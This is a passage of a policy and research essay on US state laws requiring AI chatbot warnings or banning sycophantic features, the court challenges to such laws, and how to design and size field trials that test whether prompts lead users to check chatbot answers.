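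This law targets sycophancy itself, so it doesn't depend on a 14-year-old reading a warning banner and discounting a compliment. But the banned behaviour is hard to define. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, and asked where ordinary responsiveness ends. "Well done, that's the right answer" could be flattery or teaching. CCIA (2026) worried in its request for a veto that a ban on simulating companionship could cover customer-service bots and wellness apps.

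Vague terms matter more in a ban than in a notice requirement. A company unsure whether its notice is conspicuous enough can make it bigger, but a company unsure what counts as flattery may make its chatbot curt with children or stop them from using it. California took a different approach in September 2026, with a law requiring developers to assess their models' risks to children, show what they did about those risks and submit to an independent audit. This gives companies more control over design but relies more on the auditor's judgement.

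### When a state may compel a warning

The First Amendment limits the American government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that compels a company to express a view. Few laws pass this test, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

Commercial speech gets less protection. In *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court set a test for compelled disclosures that is easier for governments to meet. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026) lists the test's three conditions: the disclosure must be purely factual and uncontroversial, be reasonably related to a government interest, and not be unduly burdensome. Courts have upheld requirements for calorie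 counts on menus and country-of-origin labels on meat as rules on commercial speech. Most of the dispute is about whether a new warning belongs in the same category and what "factual and uncontroversial" means.

Courts have ruled both ways on picture warnings for cigarettes. In 2012 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the FDA's first set, finding that the agency hadn't shown that they would directly reduce smoking. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit appeals court applied *Zauderer* to a newer set and rejected the tobacco companies' free-speech challenge. By then the FDA had changed its stated aim from cutting smoking to improving public understanding of its risks, which is much easier to show. So a government may be able to defend a warning with evidence that people learn from it, even if nobody knows whether they act on it.

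### The fight over social media labels

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Snap, Reddit and YouTube, has sued over warning laws in at least four states. Colorado's law covered users under 18. Platforms could comply by showing these users a pop-up with research-based information about social media and the developing brain. The pop-up had to appear after an hour's use in a day, or during any use between 10 pm and 6 am, and repeat at least every 30 minutes. Fines could reach $20,000 per violation.

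A federal judge blocked Colorado's warning requirement in November 2025, before it took effect. In *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Martínez (2025) called the state's goal laudable but concluded that the plaintiff, NetChoice, would probably win under strict scrutiny. Colorado had stressed that platforms could choose their own wording, but Martínez said this made no difference because the constitutional problem was making them speak at all.

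He also thought the state had less restrictive options, such as rewarding platforms that warned minors voluntarily or warning minors itself, according to CPR News' *Federal court pauses Colorado law requiring social media warnings for younger users* (2025). NetChoice similarly argued that Colorado could publicize its views itself, including through its own accounts. But the notices were meant to reach teenagers after an hour of scrolling, which a state's own post doesn't do. Colorado has appealed, with the support of 18 attorneys general, who describe the notices as fact-based information about a product.

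Minnesota's social media law is more like a cigarette warning. It would require all users, including adults, to acknowledge a mental health warning each time they sign in. NetChoice sued in April 2026. On 1 July, the day the law was due to take effect, Hoggard (2026) reported in *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked* that it was on hold.

The state argues that signing in is a sale because users give their data and attention in return for the service. It therefore compares a warning at sign-in to a safety leaflet in a gun shop, which another appeals court has allowed. It adds that tobacco companies also invoked free speech against labels while denying harms they knew about. In its brief, the state also cites an internal Meta study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness.

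NetChoice answers that the harm itself is disputed. In its complaint, quoted in MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026), it calls the mental health effects of social media a "highly controversial topic" under intense scholarly debate. Minnesota's own brief partly supports NetChoice on this point, because it quotes the surgeon general's 2023 advisory, which found broad agreement that social media can both benefit and harm children. A label that mentions only the harm may therefore be accurate but still take a side in the dispute.

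California's AB 56 and New York's social media law face the same challenge. In its suit against AB 56, NetChoice accuses the state of making websites "act as a mouthpiece" (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*). *The Right Not to Speak* (Calvert, 2026), a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that such warnings are subjective and that defending them wastes taxpayers' money. NetChoice sued New York on 13 November, a week before Hochul announced her veto of the AI notice.

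### Would a chatbot notice survive?

A notice that AI outputs may be inaccurate looks easier to defend in court than a mental health label. CCIA told Hochul that courts allow compelled warnings only where the science is beyond dispute, as with cigarettes, and that AI does not meet that standard. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all tell their users that their chatbots make mistakes. In March 2026, a federal court in California treated a law on AI companies' disclosures about their training data as a rule on commercial speech. That would help a state argue that its warning law should face a more lenient legal test.

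Legal caution pushes legislators towards general wording, which has the weakest evidence behind it. "May be inaccurate" is legally safe because it is true of every system and doesn't address any particular answer. More useful wording is harder to defend. A statement that a chatbot's flattery damages relationships, like the most severe banner in the flattery experiment, would invite the same challenge as Minnesota's label. A notice that a model often gets children's drug doses wrong might count as factual if somebody had measured it, but the state would need to measure again for the next model.

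A law requiring a company to show its sources might be more likely to survive a court challenge than one requiring a warning, because the state would not be writing the message. No court seems to have decided that question for chatbots.

### Does a disclaimer protect the company?

In the Canadian case, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found the airline negligent, seeing no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

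The ruling is weaker evidence about disclaimers than it first appears, though it should still discourage companies that hope their small print will excuse a confident wrong answer. It came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind other courts, and the case did not involve a notice beside the chat saying that answers might be wrong. Moffatt had to show that he had reasonably relied on what the chatbot told him. If there had been such a notice, the airline could have argued that his reliance was unreasonable.

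That argument might fail anyway, since an airline that invites customers to ask its chatbot about fares can hardly claim that nobody should believe the answers. It would probably work better for the maker of a general-purpose chatbot that tells people to check important information. But disclaimers didn't stop eight states from suing OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

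### Act now, or wait for evidence

Supporters of early action can point out that a notice costs almost nothing, that people are already acting on wrong answers, and that good trials take years. They do not need to claim that a notice is enough. Minnesota's legislators described their label as one part of an incremental approach, and a weak measure may make a stronger one easier to adopt later.

The main argument for waiting is that required warnings may give false assurance. Users may assume that somebody has dealt with the risk, or take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, as some of Todkar's participants did. Legislators may move on to other problems, an old complaint of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's about mandated disclosure. A company that has posted the required notice can also cite it in its defense when a customer sues. Some who argue for waiting would clearly benefit from having no rule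 at all, but CCIA's point about repetition is still sound.

Even a short delay to a stronger rule could outweigh the benefit of a notice. Suppose a notice prevents 1% of the harm from wrong answers each year, and a stronger rule would prevent 20% (both figures are invented). The notice would take ten years to prevent as much harm as the stronger rule would in six months. If adopting the notice delays the stronger rule by more than six months on average, people would be better off without the notice.

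There is little sign so far that disclosure laws have delayed stronger rules. New York followed its disclosure law for AI companions with the ban on unsafe features within a year of the disclosure law taking effect, and California followed SB 243 with its audit law. The stronger rules might still have come sooner without the earlier laws.

A more serious worry is that statutes are hard to revise, as the stale text on American cigarette packs shows.

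Colorado's social media law offered one way around this. It required the state's chief information officer to set standards for how often notices should appear and what they might contain, and to base those standards on research into whether notifications work. The officer had not yet published any standards when Martínez blocked the law, less than two months before it was due to take effect.

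## How to test a measure in real use

Colorado's officials would have found little research to base their standards on. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published randomised trial of a warning, source prompt, delay or session limit on a live general-purpose chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues found that studies in real settings are also rare for chatbots that organisations offer under their own names. Most of the evidence comes from paid participants who took part in a single session and had no personal stake in the answers.

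### Why survey experiments can mislead

Experiments can make a warning look stronger than it would be in ordinary use. Paid participants have a reason to read whatever researchers show them, and one sitting is too short for them to tire of it. Researchers also plant errors at rates no company would tolerate. Half the suggestions in the Estonian maths experiment were wrong, so a pupil who noticed one error would soon meet another. But experiments may also make a warning look weaker, because participants have nothing at stake. A parent asking about their own child's fever has more reason to check the answer than someone paid to imagine having a sick child.

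People seem to check AI answers more when they are in a study. In the experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, though some of them checked the chatbot by asking the same chatbot again. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed people's ordinary browsing in March 2025 and found that only 1% of visits to a results page with an AI Overview led to a click on a cited source. The first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of visits, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Someone who makes 100 such visits, with a 1% chance of clicking each time, has a 63% chance of opening at least one source, but still leaves about 99 summaries unchecked unless they check some other way.

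Measures that annoy people are especially hard to judge in a laboratory. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, gave 24 people short writing tasks and six awkward chatbots, one of which blurred its answer unless the user held down four keys at once. All six made people feel that the writing was more their own, but also made the work slower and harder. Customers, unlike study participants, would probably switch to another chatbot rather than hold down four keys. Chen and Gero want longer tests in more natural settings.

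### Why published effects shrink

Even trials that measure real actions can overstate a measure's effect if only the successful ones are published. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compared 74 nudges from 26 trials in academic journals with 243 nudges from 126 trials that nudge units ran with government agencies. The nudge units' set included every eligible trial, published or not. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 in the nudge units' trials, which is the gap that Chater and Loewenstein cite.

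The journal trials were much smaller. The typical nudge in them was tested on 484 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 6.3 points. The typical government nudge was tested on 10,006, enough to detect 0.8 points. In a trial of the smaller size, a result is significant only if the observed difference is about 4.4 points or more (6.3 × 1.96/2.8). So if the true effect is 1.4 points, every significant positive result from such a trial is at least three times the true effect.

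DellaVigna and Linos estimate that researchers have only about a one in ten chance of writing up and publishing a trial with no significant result. In the journal version of their paper, they attribute about 70% of the gap between the effects found in academic trials and those found in government trials to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Differences between the nudges account for most of the rest. For example, academic trials more often involved contact in person, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

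This compares two sets of trials with yes-or-no outcomes, not surveys with real life. Accuracy prompts had between a quarter and two-thirds of the effect on Facebook and Twitter that they had in surveys. We can't use either comparison to calculate a chatbot warning's effect in real use from its published effect, but both suggest planning for a smaller effect than the literature reports.

Researchers tend not to plan trials around realistically small effects. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the average effect in the government trials, the median forecast was 4 percentage points, though people who ran nudges professionally predicted 1.95. The number of participants a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so someone who plans for 4 points when the true effect is 1.4 will recruit about an eighth of the people required.

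### The field trials so far

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a field trial of a reliance measure on live chatbots. The researchers built a browser extension that sends each answer from ChatGPT or Claude to a rival company's model, which looks for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. Forty-five Americans who used chatbots for at least an hour a day installed it. In the first week, the extension recorded problems without showing them to users. In the second week, it put a small label under each answer, giving the number of issues or the words "No issues detected".

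After a flagged answer, users asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot 8.7% of the time in the first week and 10.8% in the second, but the increase was not significant. Challenges rose from 2.4% to 6.2%, while requests for sources fell from 5.0% to 3.1%. Yet 44 of the 45 users said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, and a few weeks later 26 said they were verifying answers more than before the study.

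Those recollections may be accurate, since the extension couldn't record a search in another tab. But the study had no separate control group, so anything else that changed between the two weeks would also show up as an effect. It was also far too small, since detecting a rise from 8.7% to 10.8% takes about 3,100 people per group if each contributes one answer. And participants could earn up to $40 extra for rating the labels, which gave them more reason to look at them than ordinary users would have.

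The reassuring label is more worrying than the weak result. One participant wrote that it "makes me trust the information more", although the label meant only that a second model had found no problem. That model flagged 43% of all answers. In an earlier test, it agreed with human judgements 75% of the time on whether a conversation contained a problem, about as often as another human did.

A few workplace experiments are relevant, though they don't all test whether people catch AI errors. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) gave 388 employees of a large American retailer the same AI tool and varied only the structure around it. It reported that a protocol requiring pairs of colleagues to use the AI together was associated with lower-quality documents than unstructured use. More procedure does not necessarily mean more care, though document quality is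 not the same as catching the AI's errors. An earlier field experiment by MIT and Accenture was more encouraging. It suggests that labels on possible errors and omissions can direct attention to them without reducing efficiency, according to *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* in MIT Sloan Management Review.

The larger trials in live products mostly test the AI itself, as the persona and tutor experiments did. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, randomised 1,065 people and used a browser extension to remove Google's AI summaries for some of them. On searches where a summary would normally appear, people clicked through to outside websites 0.61 times per search without it and 0.38 times with it, a reduction of 38% (the researchers later gave 39.8% in an article for ProMarket). Participants were about equally satisfied with searching either way.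 The trial measured how far summaries replace visits to websites. This is not quite the same as measuring how often people check a summary, because people without one have to click to get an answer.

### A trial of one prompt

Suppose a chatbot company wants to test a prompt that appears under medical answers. The prompt quotes the relevant line from the cited source, links to the page, and asks the user to compare the line with the answer before acting. The trial would test whether this leads people to act on fewer wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. The researchers should publish that question, the main outcome and the planned analysis before the first user sees the prompt, so that nobody can later present whichever result came out well as the main one.

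Testers must next decide what to randomise. Randomising each answer separately gives a lot of data from few people. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with 11 teaching assistants at Princeton, who received AI-drafted feedback on a random selection of students' work. But a user who learns from a prompt on Monday to compare doses may do so on Tuesday without one. Because the Tuesday answer counts towards the control group, the prompt would look less useful than it was. For a consumer chatbot, it is better to randomise by user account rather than by browser, since many people use both a phone and a laptop.

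Where people work or study together, the unit should be the team or the school. A nurse who sees the prompt may tell the rest of the ward about it. Randomising groups costs statistical power, because people in the same group resemble each other. The required number of users rises by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation between its members. With teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.05, the trial needs almost twice as many people.

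The control group should get the same answers with the same source links, but no prompt. Otherwise the trial would test the links as well. The software should also record each time a control user would have seen the prompt. Agarwal and Sen did this with Google's summaries, so they could compare searches that showed a summary with searches that would have shown one. They could also check the method on searches that triggered no summary, where the two groups clicked about equally often. A trial of a medical prompt could make the same check by comparing the groups' behaviour after recipe questions, which should not trigger the prompt.

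The outcomes follow the chain from notice to action:

| Outcome | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt seen | It stays on the screen for a few seconds | People may not read it |
| Source opened | The user clicks the link | People may open a page without reading it, or find what they need in the quoted line |
| Answer corrected | The user challenges the answer or asks for a correction | Many people correct an answer silently |
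| Decision made | A message the next day asks a random sample what they did | People misremember, or give the respectable answer |
| Harm avoided | Health records, with the user's consent | Serious harm is too rare for most trials |

Clicks are easy to count, but as a main outcome they miss people who check an answer without clicking, such as someone who reads the quoted line, sees that it matches and closes the app. Search companies have the same difficulty. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes an experiment in which clicks went up while the estimated number of people who found their answer without clicking went down. Anyone judging by clicks alone would have seen a clear gain.

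A test should treat people's decisions as the main outcome and use the earlier steps to explain them. If people open more sources but decide the same way, the sources may be too hard to read. If they see the prompt but open nothing, the problem comes before they reach the sources.

Harm is usually too rare for a trial to show whether a measure reduces it. If one user in 10,000 comes to serious harm from a wrong answer and a prompt prevents a fifth of those cases, a trial would need about 3.5 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

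Right answers belong in the trial too, so that it measures both error rates.

### Finding out which answers were wrong

In ordinary use, nobody grades the AI's answers, so researchers usually plant errors, as they did in most of the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues tabulated. Bean and colleagues instead let members of the public use language models on ten medical scenarios and relied on errors that arose naturally. People with a model's help did no better than people using their ordinary resources, even though the models did well when tested alone. A company therefore can't infer how its users will decide from its model's test scores.

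For the medical prompt, the best method is probably to have clinicians grade a sample of real answers afterwards, without knowing which group each user was in. The sampling method must be the same for both groups. Grading only the answers that users challenged would miss the errors that they accepted.

Grading has to be very accurate when errors are rare. Suppose 50 answers in 1,000 are wrong, and a clinician correctly classifies 95% of the wrong answers and 95% of the right ones. The clinician will mark about 48 wrong answers and about 48 right answers as wrong. Half of the answers marked wrong are therefore right, and a real effect on wrong answers would look about half its size. If an answer counts as wrong only when two clinicians mark it wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the count will include about 45 wrong answers and only about two right ones.

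This method raises two ethical problems. Clinicians will read users' private messages, so users should consent and the company should remove names first. Clinicians may also find that someone has received a dangerous answer, so grading everything six months later would be indefensible unless someone screened for urgent cases in the meantime and contacted those users.

Researchers can avoid both problems by setting tasks with known answers, such as asking users to find the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. They don't have to read private conversations, and they can give users the correct answer at the end of the task. But this method has many of the same problems as survey experiments, because users are doing the researcher's task and don't need the answer themselves. It works best as a supplement, with a small group, to test whether people who open a source find the error.

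The third possibility is to plant errors with users' knowledge. Users would agree in advance to receive some false answers over the coming month, and the software would correct each one as soon as they had made a decision. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes a browser extension that replaces Reddit posts with constructed ones on the participant's own screen and keeps any votes and comments on them from reaching Reddit. A similar extension could alter a chatbot's answers and help limit the harm, though it couldn't stop someone from repeating a false answer to a friend.

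Telling people that some answers contain planted errors makes them more vigilant, but hiding the errors would be wrong whenever a false answer could hurt someone. Planted errors are acceptable in answers about museum opening hours if participants consent, but even consent doesn't make them acceptable in medical answers.

### How many users

For a yes-or-no outcome such as opening a source, the number of users needed in each group is about

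*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of users who do it without and with the prompt. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. To detect a rise in checking from 10% to 12%, a trial needs about 3,800 users per group.

The starting rate of 10% may be too high. If people opened sources as rarely as they do under Google's summaries, the same proportional rise would be from 1% to 1.2%, and a test would need nearly 43,000 users per group to detect it.

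A trial has to be much larger when its outcome can be measured only in users who get a wrong answer. Suppose a measure raises the share of these users who reject the answer from 10% to 12%, and only 5% of all users get an answer known to be wrong during the trial. The trial needs about 3,800 such users per group, so the researchers have to recruit about 76,000 people per group (3,800/0.05).

Testers also have to correctly identify the users whom the prompt could have helped. If they compared everybody in the two groups, the 95% whom it could not have helped would dilute a two-point effect to a tenth of a point. Detecting that would take about 1.4 million users per group, assuming a similar rate of rejection among everyone else.

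Clinicians would also need nearly 13,000 hours to grade one answer per user once across both groups, at five minutes per answer. A second AI model could use the same rule in both groups to pick out the answers most likely to be wrong, and clinicians could grade only those. The trial would then cover the kinds of error that the second model can spot, which may not be the kinds that fool people.

Underreliance is easier to measure but harder to rule out. With 77,000 users per group, about 73,000 would get a right answer. If 5% of them rejected it when no prompt was shown, the trial could detect a rise to about 5.3%. That rise would mean about 230 more right answers rejected, compared with 77 more wrong ones. A trial of this size could therefore only just detect the harm from a prompt that made users reject three more right answers for each additional wrong one.

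A university can't feasibly find 77,000 people for a test, though a company with hundreds of millions of users can do so in an afternoon. An academic team would do better to measure how often a few thousand users open sources, test whether a smaller group detects errors in set tasks, and state openly how the two measures differ.

### What can go wrong over several months

A trial should run for months, because a prompt is most noticeable when it is new. Twitter's users cancelled fewer replies the second time they saw its prompt. The researchers could also randomise frequency, so that one group sees the medical prompt every time, a second group sees it one time in five, and a third group sees it only on questions about doses. They should compare each person's responses to the first and twentieth prompts, because people who see twenty prompts are unusually heavy users.

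The difference between groups matters more than the level in either one. In the Princeton trial, teaching assistants gave less feedback and used the AI's drafts less as the semester went on, but they still gave more feedback with the drafts than in the control condition. Effects can also grow over time, as in the Agnes AI experiment, where Li and colleagues found that the warm persona's effect on the number of sessions was larger later in the 18 days.

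People also change what they ask. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Hannah Li (2026) gives an example of two models that draft emails. The better model impresses its users, who move on to harder requests, while the other model's users stick to routine ones. The better model does at least as well on both kinds of request, yet its overall success rate over two rounds is about 81%, against 87% for the worse one.

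A prompt can cause the same problem. If it makes people nervous about asking the chatbot about doses, the prompted group will get fewer wrong answers without having checked anything. The cleanest comparison uses each person's first medical question after the trial begins, which they ask before they have seen the prompt. For later questions, the researchers should report the mix of topics in each group along with the results. Researchers commonly discard the first few weeks to remove the effect of novelty, but Li points out that this can make the problem worse, because the groups' questions have had more time to become different.

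Some users will respond to a measure by switching to another chatbot. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), a lecturer describes building a tutor that wouldn't give answers. It was excellent for students who wanted to learn but useless for the others, who had an ordinary chatbot "two browser tabs away". In a trial of a source prompt, a user who opens a rival chatbot may be avoiding the prompt or following it, and researchers can find out which only by asking the user.

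Unequal dropout between groups can make an ineffective measure appear to work. If a trial has 1,000 users in each group and 100 in each check their answers, the prompt has had no effect. But if the prompt irritates 150 of the people who never check, and they stop using the chatbot, then 100 of the 850 left in the prompted group check, or 11.8%. The trial would appear to show almost exactly the rise from 10% to 12% that it was designed to detect. The remedy is to keep all 1,000 prompted users in the calculation and to follow up those who left.

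Agarwal and Sen redirected a third group's searches to Google's conversational AI Mode. More people in that group uninstalled the extension, and some installed other software to get around it. The researchers therefore treated that group's results as exploratory.

A few heavy users can dominate a trial's results. If 90 people ask one medical question each and ten people ask 50 each, the ten receive 85% of the answers. An average over answers would mostly describe those ten, so the main result should be an average over people. Heavy users also turn up first, so a trial that lasts a few days gives them too much weight. They are also the most likely to tire of a prompt, so researchers should measure its effect on them separately. If heavy users make up a tenth of all users, detecting a given effect among them takes ten times as many recruits as detecting it among all users, and researchers need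 to plan for that at the start.

### Getting access to users

A company can do nearly all of this by itself. It can randomise accounts, log what people do and run the trial for as long as it likes, as bet365 did with its deposit-limit menus. But it also chooses what to measure and whether to publish the results. Sometimes outsiders analyse a company's trial later. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) uses an experiment in which the Washington Post gave some of 37,561 readers an AI answer, with links to its articles, above the ordinary search results. The share of readers who got the AI answer varied from day to day, and there were small but statistically significant differences between the groups before their first search. The researchers could adjust for this, but they relied on the newspaper's assurance that it had assigned readers independently of their characteristics.

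It is better to involve outsiders from the beginning, as Danske Bank did with the Behavioural Insights Team in its trial. They need a written right to publish the results, whatever they are. The two nudge units in DellaVigna and Linos's study set a good example by keeping a record of every trial they ran, including the 87% that nobody had written up in a paper. Without those records, people might still accept the 8.7-point effect reported in journals as accurate.

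Researchers can use a browser extension to test a measure without any company's permission. The extension can change what people see in the chatbot they already use and record what they do next. If it is done well, the change can go largely unnoticed. In Agarwal and Sen's study, over 95% of people in the two main groups noticed no change or weren't sure. The researchers also asked whether people had moved to another browser or device, and found no meaningful difference between those groups. But the extension worked only in Chrome on a computer, so it missed questions asked on phones, which presumably include many medical ones.

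Studies that use extensions also lose many participants. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a trial of different ways to order social media posts, 16,823 people installed the extension, 9,386 kept it active for at least a week, and 3,739 completed the final survey. The groups showed no sign of dropping out at different rates, so the comparison may still be fair, but it describes people who were unusually willing to stay in a study. In *Safety Nudges*, 419 people began the eligibility survey, 134 qualified, and 45 finished the study.

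Researchers can instead build their own chat client on top of a commercial model, which gives them control over every part of it but also means they have to keep it running. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) reports a seven-week randomised trial of a nutrition chatbot on the messaging app Telegram, during which the chatbot temporarily lost access to participants' meal records and bugs sometimes made it unusable for about an hour. Participants also had to use it at least five times a week, which is quite different from using a chatbot because they want to know something. A custom client suits a school or clinic that would otherwise have no chatbot, but people who already have ChatGPT are unlikely to move their real questions to it.

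When similar laws take effect at different times in different states, researchers can study measures that nobody randomised. They could take the change in behaviour in a state after its law begins and subtract the change over the same months in a state without one. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) uses this kind of before-and-after comparison to estimate how Google's introduction of AI Overviews affected visits to Wikipedia. Its main weakness is that only some readers of English Wikipedia were in the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches, so the estimate is probably smaller than the effect on people who saw a summary.

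Dilution would be much worse for the companion chatbot laws. If 1% of a chatbot's use came from people who reached a three-hour reminder, and the reminder cut their use by a tenth, total use would fall by only 0.1%. Researchers would need the companies' logs to find those people. The laws also introduce crisis referrals alongside reminders, which makes their effects hard to separate, and a company may adopt the strictest state's rules everywhere, leaving no unaffected states for comparison. Still, nine of these laws start in 2027, and a before-and-after study would need data collected before they take effect.
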